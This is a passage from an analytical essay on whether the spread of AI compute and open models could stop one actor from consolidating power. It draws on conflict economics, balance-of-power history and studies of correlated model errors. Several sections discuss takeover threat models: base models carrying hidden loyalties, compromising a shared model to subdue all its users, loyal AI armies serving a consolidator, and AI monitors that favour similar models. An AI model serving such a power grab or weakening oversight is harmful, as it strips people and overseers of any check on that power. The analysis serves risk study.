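More organisations use this compute than own it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest runs other companies' models and services, which somewhat eases the worry that a single laboratory will dominate. But most of these users rent their compute. Epoch AI noted that even OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs from the large cloud companies, which can refuse to renew the contracts.

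The chips are also concentrated in one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Epoch worked out these shares mainly from customs records, since almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. These records can show where a chip first arrived, but not whether it was later smuggled elsewhere.

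The imbalance is growing. The American share of new compute was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, and its average chip is only about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. The article attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker chip models. New purchases matter because the amount of compute added each quarter doubles every nine months, so chips bought in 2023 will soon be a small part of the total.

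Very large sites hold only part of the world's AI computing power. As of July 2026, more than 60 giant AI data centres were running or under construction, with computing power equal to about 12 million H100 chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, estimates that this is roughly 27 per cent of the compute in use worldwide, and counts three Chinese sites among the largest 60. A university with 180 H100s could load ten copies of Kimi K3, while the giant data centres together could load more than half a million.

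Where the chips are may be a bigger problem for the counterweight claim than who owns them. Five rival companies might refuse to help each other take power, but all five answer to the same government.

### Who uses open models

Estimates of open-model use vary greatly, and most come from organisations with something to gain. A survey of about 1,400 developers, commissioned by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, found that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a finished product. When asked what made open models difficult to use, 27 per cent mentioned the cost of computing and 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

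Mozilla also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by volume had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But the figures cover only OpenRouter's own traffic, and its customers are people who like to compare models and prices.

By contrast, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that three providers handle about 88 per cent of large American companies' use of AI through paid interfaces. The estimate is cited in an article in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) by an employee of Reflection, a company that signed the July letter in support of open weights. It may miss models that companies run on their own machines, since they don't have to pay anyone for each request.

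A high share for open models doesn't necessarily mean many independent users, because users may run the models through a hosting company. They can change hosts, but they still rent the computing power. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

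A lag in months doesn't tell us how much weaker the follower is, because that depends on how fast AI is improving. If the lag is *L* months and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by how long the same work takes a person. It also estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long. If a closed model succeeds at a 12-hour task half the time, an open one can do a task of about 7 hours equally reliably.

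Lyptus Research found a similar result for hacking. The Decoder reports that open models in the study trailed the leader by about 5.7 months and that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 5.7 months. The leader could therefore complete tasks about twice as long as open models could.

The factor grows quickly if doublings speed up and the lag stays the same:

| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
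|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 7 months | 2.4 | 5 | 128 |
| 10 months | 3.5 | 10 | 1,024 |

In a slow transition, then, the lag does little to weaken the counterweight claim. An actor whose AI can handle tasks a bit more than half as long as the leader's can still do most of the same work, perhaps by dividing it into smaller pieces. The difference in chips would matter more, since the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China. Compute can also make up for an older model. In Lyptus's tests, letting GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million raised the length of task it could manage from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the pace Lyptus measured, that equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the lag. An actor with plenty of chips and an open model might therefore keep up with one that has a better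 model but few chips, though consolidators are likely to have both a better model and plenty of chips.

In a fast transition, the same lag of 4.4 months could be decisive. If the amount of work AI can manage doubled every month, a follower whose AI could manage a week's work would face a leader whose AI could manage about five months' work. If laboratories also use their models internally for 114 days before release, the lag grows by almost four months. The leader's AI could then manage 2.8 times as much work as the follower's at today's pace, up from 1.7 times. With monthly doubling, the ratio would rise from 21 to about 270.

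Progress is still nowhere near that fast, although it seems to have accelerated. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Scores rose by about one point a month before April and more than two a month after. Epoch changed its scoring method in between, but that moved scores by only about one point on average.

The calculation also assumes that the lag stays the same as progress speeds up, which may be wrong. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the gap on other benchmarks is growing, which is a reason to doubt this. Followers could also use AI to speed up their research. If that shortened their lag in the same proportion as the doubling time, the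 leader's advantage would stay at 1.74 however fast AI improved. But a follower would need AI that was good at research and enough chips to run experiments. If the leading laboratories kept their best research models to themselves and continued to get most of the new chips, the lag would be more likely to grow.

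## Whether rival powers balance each other or one pulls ahead

A lag of a few months threatens the balance between rivals only if the leader can turn a small advantage into a larger one. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Jack Hirshleifer (1995) worked out when this happens. By anarchy he meant any system whose members can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include states competing for the world's resources, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, and gold miners fending off claim jumpers. Such a system can be orderly, and its members may stay independent for a long time. But it can also collapse into a free-for-all in which nobody can hold on to anything, or into a hierarchy, which would be a singleton if it covered the whole world.

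Each contestant in the model divides its resources between production and fighting. A formula called a contest success function then turns fighting effort into shares of the prize. If two rivals put efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, their shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ satisfy

*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*F*₁/*F*₂)^*m*

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness parameter. When *m* is 1, a side that fights twice as hard as its rival wins twice as much. When *m* is 2, it wins four times as much, and when *m* is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as much. Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if *m* is low enough and every contestant's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

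### When a small lead grows

The dividing line is *m* = 1, because winnings from one round pay for the next. Suppose two rivals always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and whatever each wins becomes its resources for the following round. The ratio of their strengths then changes by a simple rule:

new ratio = (old ratio)^*m*

If one side starts with a 10 per cent lead, the ratio develops as follows:

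| Round | *m* = 0.8 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 39 |

When *m* is 1.2, the leader is less than twice as strong after ten rounds, and most of the growth comes in the last five rounds. Rivals who wait for clear evidence that they are losing might therefore respond too late.

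When *m* is below 1, a head start disappears over time, but a side with a lasting advantage stays ahead. Suppose one side gets 10 per cent more fighting power from the same resources in every round. The ratio then settles at 1.1 raised to the power *m*/(1 − *m*), which is about 1.5 when *m* is 0.8 and about 6 when *m* is 0.95. Better chips or a better research method could give this kind of advantage if rivals never managed to copy it.

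Hirshleifer's second condition limits how many rivals can survive. Suppose rivals hold 100 units of resources in total, each uses half of its share for fighting, and each needs at least 4 of the remaining units to survive. Even if they divide the resources equally, at most twelve can survive. Open weights could raise that limit, since a country that can download a capable model doesn't have to pay to train one. This would ease the survival condition without directly changing *m*.

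### Why weaker rivals sometimes hold on

The example above assumes that both sides fight equally hard for their size, but the weaker side often has reason to fight harder. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* explains an earlier model by Hirshleifer in which each side chooses its own effort and *m* equals 1. If the sides have 60 and 40 units, each does best by spending 25 on weapons. The stronger side then produces 35 units and the weaker one 15, and because they are equally armed, they split the total of 50 evenly.

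Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gives up little by producing less, because most of what it can win is its rival's output. The two sides' incomes stay equal until one has three times the resources of the other. Beyond that point, the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting, and the income gap is still smaller than the resource gap. If one side has 90 units of resources and the other has 10, their incomes are about 2.2 to 1. Hirshleifer's historical examples were the Vietnam War and the poor nomads who preyed on rich cities and empires.

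If compute were the only resource that mattered, the sevenfold American lead over China would be far too large for the two sides to end up equal, though China would still do better than its share of chips suggests. But the model assumes that everything the stronger side produces is open to seizure, which isn't true of data centres on another continent. Fearon, a political scientist, also notes that states in such models choose how much to arm but not whether to attack. Such models therefore can't show whether the leading state would risk a war or whether a rival's weapons would deter it.

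Other economists have found Hirshleifer too pessimistic about anarchy. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, describe several replies. Kevin Dowd argued that rivals can develop customs and use private judges to settle disputes, because they gain from dealing with each other again. Grossman, Kim and Mendoza changed the model so that contestants fight with their own time and effort. Because nobody can take these from them, losing one round no longer leaves a contestant weaker in the next, and anarchy survives even without strongly diminishing returns to fighting. Their assumption would fit a country whose strength lay in its people, but not one whose strength lay in its chips, which an enemy can seize or destroy.

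Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, added conflict inside each group. Members would rather let their comrades do the fighting, so a group never uses its full strength. Anarchy can then last even when *m* is above 1, though it becomes easier to upset as *m* rises. AI could remove this limit on a group's strength. Loyal AI systems wouldn't leave the fighting to others, so a consolidator who relied on an army of them could use nearly all its strength. Buterin counted infighting among the things that used to hold large actors back, for much the same reason.

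### Whether AI raises or lowers decisiveness

None of these works estimates *m* for AI, and there are reasons to expect it to rise and reasons to expect it to fall. The strongest reason to expect a rise is that AI can help build better AI, so a leader can use its advantage to get further ahead. AI could also make victories more complete. A flaw that one hacking model finds may exist in thousands of military computers, and an attacker could exploit it in all of them within hours. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to the one nuclear weapons gave.

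The comparison with nuclear weapons also suggests how decisiveness could fall. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had no answer to them. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, extra warheads added little. A state with 5,000 warheads still can't safely attack one with 200, which in Hirshleifer's terms is a contest with a very low *m*. So a technology can be very decisive while only one side has it and hardly decisive once both do. If AI works this way, diffusion would help the weaker side catch up and also make further advantages less useful to the stronger one. But this requires some amount of AI to be enough for defence however much the other side has. That might be true of protecting a fixed number of computers, but it wouldn't be true of a drone arms race, where each side needs to match the other's numbers.

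Diminishing returns, such as those in Ord's rule of thumb for inference, also lower *m*. Factories, mines and armies take time to build, even with excellent plans.

Diffusion enters the worked example as catch-up. Suppose that in each round, copying cancels a fraction *c* of the gap, so that a ratio *r* becomes *r*^(1 − *c*). The rule is then

new ratio = (old ratio)^(*m*(1 − *c*))

The lead shrinks if *m*(1 − *c*) is below 1. When *m* is 1.2, copying has to close more than a sixth of the gap in each round. If it closes only a tenth, the leader still pulls ahead, but after 20 rounds it is about 1.6 times as strong as its rival, compared with 39 times without copying. Weak diffusion can therefore greatly slow the growth of the lead even where it can't restore a balance.

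The length of a round also matters. If AI lets the leader finish a round in one month instead of six, while followers still need several months to copy each advance, *c* falls in every round even though followers copy as fast as before. For the same reason, a constant lag becomes more dangerous when progress speeds up.

### How often states have balanced

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state threatens to dominate, the others will arm themselves or join forces to stop it. Much of the evidence for it comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory with eight case studies of pre-modern and non-European systems. The cases, which also appear in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), include the ancient Near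 East under Assyria, the Mediterranean as Rome expanded, and the warring states of ancient China.

Balancing often failed. Wohlforth and colleagues found that lasting hegemonies formed routinely and that, where none formed, balancing was seldom the main reason. Balancing failed partly because each threatened state preferred to leave the resistance to others, and partly because rulers couldn't always tell which neighbour would become the greatest danger. Conquerors did best when they could govern and tax what they took, because each conquest then funded the next. This is the feedback in Hirshleifer's model, and it was weaker where a conqueror lacked the officials to run a large empire.

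A divided system can end quickly, as it did in ancient China. Several large states had competed there for centuries before one of them, Qin, conquered its last six major rivals in nine years, from 230 to 221 BC. The companion book covers this case in the chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007).

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a political scientist's review of four books in Duck of Minerva, concludes that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory can't survive the evidence, though a weak version might. This weakens the simplest form of the counterweight claim, which expects many capable states to restrain any actor trying to consolidate power, out of self-interest. Diffusion can give states the means to do this, but each still has a reason to leave the work to others.

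But none of these empires covered the world, and people outside them could still interfere. Levine and Modica argue in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* that outsiders matter a great deal. In their model, stronger societies tend to absorb weaker ones until one dominates, but the more influence outsiders have, the less of the time there is a hegemony. To explain why Europe and India were harder to unite than China, they compare each region's population with that of outsiders. England had about 8 per cent as many people as continental Europe and Scandinavia about 5 per cent, while Central Asia had about 5 per cent as many as India. Mongolia had less than half a per cent as many as China.

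Levine and Modica also describe an outside power that kept intervening in Europe's wars, always on the weaker side. Water protected the outsiders in Europe's case, and deserts and mountains protected them in India's. If Levine and Modica are right, a fairly small power can keep a much larger region divided, as long as it is safe from attack and willing to interfere. But they compare only a few regions, and the Mongols did conquer China despite their small numbers. Unlike Europe, a world government would have no outsiders at all.

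### Cheap weapons and costly ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay from October 1945, Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as there is no way to counter it.

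Orwell's best evidence was the age of the musket and the rifle. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make a musket, and he thought this made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex, but scores of countries could produce them and they were easy to smuggle, so even poor nations could fight for independence. Two wars in Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), one of his examples, fit the rule. The country's army defeated Italy in 1896 with imported rifles, but forty years later Italy conquered the country with the help of aircraft and poison gas. The change from bronze to iron, which Drago and Laine cite, also fits.

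Other cases don't fit Orwell's rule. Japanese smiths learned to make muskets in the sixteenth century, and the warlords who used them united the country under a military government that lasted until 1868. European armies conquered most of Africa in the age of the rifle. Both sides in these wars could get cheap weapons, but the side with better organisation and more money made better use of them. The United States and Britain, meanwhile, remained democracies while they built expensive weapons such as bombers and battleships. Orwell expected exceptions, and his rule is best read as a tendency.

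George Orwell thought the atomic bomb would be as hard to make as a battleship. He predicted that two or three "monstrous super-states" would divide the world, tacitly agree not to bomb each other, and threaten only people who couldn't retaliate. Unable to conquer one another, they might rule indefinitely, in an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". That would be lock-in under several independent powers rather than one.

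The superpowers avoided a nuclear war with each other, as Orwell predicted. But he also expected the outlook for subject peoples to become still more hopeless, yet dozens of colonies became independent in the following decades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), he was no more farsighted than anyone else in 1945 about what happens when a super-state collapses. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without losing a war to its rival. The breakup is evidence against the idea that military stalemate between states prevents political change inside them, at least where people can compare their country with others and soldiers can refuse orders. A regime with tight control over information and loyal AI systems would have less to fear from such comparisons and refusals.

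AI doesn't fit into either of Orwell's two classes of weapon. Training a frontier model is as demanding as building a battleship, but copying an open one costs almost nothing, and running it at scale is expensive again. If one copy of a good model can do something decisive, such as finding a flaw that lets someone disable a surveillance system, AI resembles the rifle. If victory goes to whoever runs the most copies, it resembles the battleship, even when everyone has the same weights. Orwell also saw danger in weapons that are easy to make. He wrote that a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state or plunged the world into barbarism. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario is a version of the second outcome.

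### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the leader in AI could produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output just by growing faster. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

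When two countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between their economies stays constant. AGI might change this, because a country could invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, output follows the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Take two economies of size 1.1 and 1, with *k* equal to 1. The ratio between them is 1.22 at time 0.5 and 1.83 at time 0.8, and by time 0.9 it has reached 11. No real economy can follow this curve for long, since it soon reaches infinity, but for a while a 10 per cent lead behaves as it does in Hirshleifer's model when *m* is above 1.

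Trade is the first obstacle to one country pulling ahead. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the United States, with about 25 per cent of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc that contained everyone else. The leader would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying today's ratio of American to foreign output, roughly 1 to 3, by eight would give the United States about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

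The leader would also lose some of what it now buys abroad. No country can make advanced chips alone, and replacing ASML's machines would mean rediscovering decades of engineering. But if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and it could expect to recover quickly if output was doubling every year or faster. It might also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get better terms.

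Forethought takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods because they adopted technology that others had invented. AI developers have copied each other too. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 helped others reproduce it, and rivals can distil any model that is for sale. A government that wanted to stop this copying would have to block spies and hackers and forbid its own companies from making profitable sales.

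Ordinary business might spread technology even if no developer released any weights. AGI would provide mental labour, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would build robots in Germany and use them to build more. Customers of hosted AI, whom Buterin doesn't count as independent actors, could then end up with factories, which an American company can't switch off as easily as an account. These customers would be less secure if American firms used their profits to buy the factories, or prevented their AI systems from helping foreign customers copy the technology.

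One commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less diffusion. If AI systems do all the research, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The leader's systems would also be better at keeping hackers out. The commenter concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, perhaps only months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. On this view, published weights would still spread, but the leading laboratory would have little reason to publish its best ones.

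Both accounts could be right about different periods. Spying becomes harder once people no longer work in the laboratory, but sales remain attractive to the leader for as long as it needs foreign factories. The outcome then depends on whether followers acquire enough industry and capable AI before the leader stops needing those factories.

Forethought also considers whether actors might refuse to join a bloc that could pull ahead, for fear that it would later split and leave them behind. If the world consisted of 100 equal actors, 51 could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology could overcome this fear, however, and a single country wouldn't have it, since its government could stop part of the economy from splitting off.

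Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. The United States and its allies are the most likely to attempt this, by extending their chip controls to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try, and could use obedient AI to stop companies from selling abroad. Diffusion and domestic checks on power therefore support each other, because competing firms that are free to sell will tend to spread technology the government would rather keep at home.

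A company could attempt the same thing, though Forethought thinks it would probably fail. Even with a monopoly on frontier AI, the company would need more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. Starting from $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI first improved itself rapidly through software progress.

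An economic lead might not last, because growth must slow near the limits of technology and followers could then catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space. Far more energy is available there, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, its share of output would stay high even after everyone had the same technology. That would turn its lead into lock-in, and later diffusion of AI could do little to reverse it.

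### How strong a holdout must be

A country can stay out of a dominant bloc without matching its strength if other countries need it while the bloc is forming. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model this bargaining among states that seek only to gain more of a resource, which also determines who wins conflicts. Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of it. Any two can defeat the third, so even the smallest is a valuable ally. If the shares are 60, 25 and 15, the largest state needs no ally, and the other two can't stop it even together.

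Size matters less for a country that supplies something irreplaceable. The Netherlands has a small share of world output, but chipmakers depend on its company ASML. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan use the United States' need for their help in beating China to AGI as leverage. Davidson fears that otherwise superintelligence could leave the United States with something like 99 per cent of world output. This leverage would disappear once the race was over or AI had learned to make what these countries supply, so they would have to bargain early. Open weights add little leverage, since a model that anyone can download is useful to the country that has it but gives others no reason to make concessions.

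Nuclear weapons could protect a holdout without allies. The number of warheads that reach their targets in retaliation is roughly

*N*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

where *N* is the size of the arsenal, *s* the fraction that an attacker destroys before launch, and *d* the fraction of the rest that its defences stop. With 200 warheads, *s* at 95 per cent and *d* at 90 per cent, one warhead gets through on average, which might be enough to deter an attack. If both figures rose to 99 per cent, the holdout would need 10,000 warheads to expect the same result.

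AI could raise both figures, for instance by tracking submarines and mobile launchers, guiding interceptors, or breaking into command networks. It could also help the holdout hide its weapons and secure its networks. The leader has the harder task, because it must find almost every weapon and can't test a surprise attack against the real arsenal. A leader that estimated *s* at 99 per cent but feared it might be 80 would have to plan for twenty times as many surviving warheads. Deterrence could therefore last well after the leader had much better AI, although it would become less reliable if the leader kept outgrowing its rival and could afford ever larger defences.

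A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can credibly threaten to use it against an invader, but much less credibly against a rival whose economy is growing too fast. Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotaging data centres partly because states need a smaller threat that they would be willing to carry out. If sabotage failed, the leading country could outgrow a nuclear-armed rival and claim most of the solar system without invading it. The rival would keep its own government and might offer refuge and an example to people elsewhere, but it would have little influence over the rest of the world.

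## Whether many users of a few models are independent actors

A holdout strengthens the balance of power only if it can keep resisting when others have been subdued. Suppose a consolidator tries to subdue 100 actors and has a 90 per cent chance of success against each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it subdues all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Now suppose that each actor relies on one of three AI models, and that compromising a model subdues all its users. If the consolidator has an independent 90 per cent chance of compromising each model, the chance that it subdues all 100 actors is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

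On average, 90 actors fall in both cases. But when the actors are independent, some almost always survive, usually about ten. With three models, all the users of a given model fall together. Most of the time no actors survive, and in most other cases only the users of one model do, about a third of the actors.

Reliance on a few models can tie actors together in three ways:

- A provider, or the government it answers to, can cut off everyone who uses a hosted model.
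- Separately trained models can have the same errors and values, so an attack or a piece of propaganda that works on one may work on the others.
- A base model, meaning one that other developers adapt, can carry a flaw or a hidden loyalty into everything they build from it.

Open weights protect users from being cut off from a model, but they don't make different models' errors less similar. They can also increase reliance on a common base model, because adapting a free one is much cheaper than training a new one.

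### How sensible choices produce a monoculture

Actors can end up using the same model without being forced to. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that such a monoculture can be harmful even when everyone in it has chosen well. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone who uses the rule fails on the same cases.

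Suppose the best model misses 10 per cent of attempts to break into a network, and two weaker models each miss 20 per cent. If two security agencies both use the best model, the same 10 per cent of attacks get past both. If each uses a different weaker model, and the models' misses are independent, only 4 per cent of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But each agency would then miss more attacks itself, so neither has a reason to give up the best model on its own initiative.

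*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) tested the idea that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or models, will produce more uniform outcomes. On algorithmic fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably increased how often the same individuals lost out everywhere. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended heavily on how they adapted it. Two users of one base model may therefore be more independent than they look, and two companies that train separate models on the same data may be less so.

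### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

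Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the firm Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm ranks the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that difference is legitimate, since good judges should agree that some applicants don't suit the job. But having 20 firms with a choice of models can still give little protection to someone the models tend to underrate.

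Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity after allowing for accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right. Their measure builds on the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they actually match on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. They found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, open models that stay close to the frontier will also share more of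 the frontier models' mistakes, so spreading capability successfully would make the models people use less independent.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers. After allowing for each model's accuracy, they still found that the markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A government that used one AI system to check another for errors or sabotage might therefore get less reassurance than it expected.

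Raghavan and Nikhil Garg, one of Kim's co-authors, later helped write a challenge to these findings, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). It points out that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose each model gets 5 per cent of the easy questions wrong and 55 per cent of the hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. Two models with nothing in common except the questions will then both be wrong on about 15 per cent of them, rather than the 9 per cent suggested by each model's overall error rate of 30 per cent.

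When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the same kinds of data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, which can hide a monoculture. OpenAI's models looked unrelated to one another when analysed alone, because the method treated any blind spot they all shared as a hard question. The correlation reappeared when Jo and colleagues added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

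One way around this problem is to measure difficulty with people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry as much information as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2. A hundred such models would count as only 2.5, and no number of them could exceed 2.6. Kohli's figures for human annotators on three tasks of this kind range from 4 to 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. How much people disagreed about an item explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main task, so difficulty for humans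 isn't the main cause. The models may still find different things difficult than people do.

AI models' forecasts are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. At that level, any number of models would count as at most 1.3 independent ones. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were still much more accurate than the best model, so people remained a useful independent check.

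These counts measure how much an actor gains by averaging several opinions, not the chance that everybody fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains that correlations between pairs can't determine that chance. Three models that are each wrong half the time can look independent in pairs and yet all be wrong together on a quarter of questions, or on none. The paper therefore counted joint failures directly. On a mathematics test, all 17 models failed together on about 5 per cent of questions. On a graduate-level science test, each of the 130 questions that the paper could check was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

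*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from a benchmark. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. But on 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model answered correctly. This is more encouraging for a counterweight than for majority voting, because a few actors who see through a deception might be able to warn the rest.

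Whether models fail together because they share training data or because the question is hard makes little difference to the counterweight claim, since a consolidator can exploit the failure either way. The cause does matter for the remedy, because training more varied models would help only if shared training is the cause. These tests also used ordinary questions, whereas a consolidator would look for cases where every model fails, so the averages could understate the danger from a deliberate attack.

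### Whether models also share ideas and values

If most people took advice from AI systems with the same outlook, this monoculture could help lock in a set of values even if no one attacked the systems. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this kind of uniformity in more than 70 models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request. They then measured similarity with software that places texts with similar meanings close together. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

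*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity, even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Answers in the original study passed that threshold two or three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the uniformity.

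Schaeffer and colleagues also found plenty of repetition when they tested 15 newer models. About 80 per cent of the models' metaphors compared time to a river. People might also choose rivers, but there is no matched sample of human answers for comparison. The researchers could reliably increase variety just by changing the instructions, which suggests that much of the uniformity is a default that users can override.

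Findings about metaphors may also not apply to political values. In a 2024 study, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, including open-weight ones, and most gave left-of-centre answers. He could move a model left or right with modest fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, but it is unsurprising that the two countries' models differ on such subjects.

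Those differences help prevent a single worldwide outlook, as long as people use models from both countries. Within one country, a government could still benefit if most products had the slant it preferred. Questionnaires also can't measure how much a chatbot's slant changes its users' beliefs, and it would have to change them on a large scale to lock anything in.

### Who builds on whom

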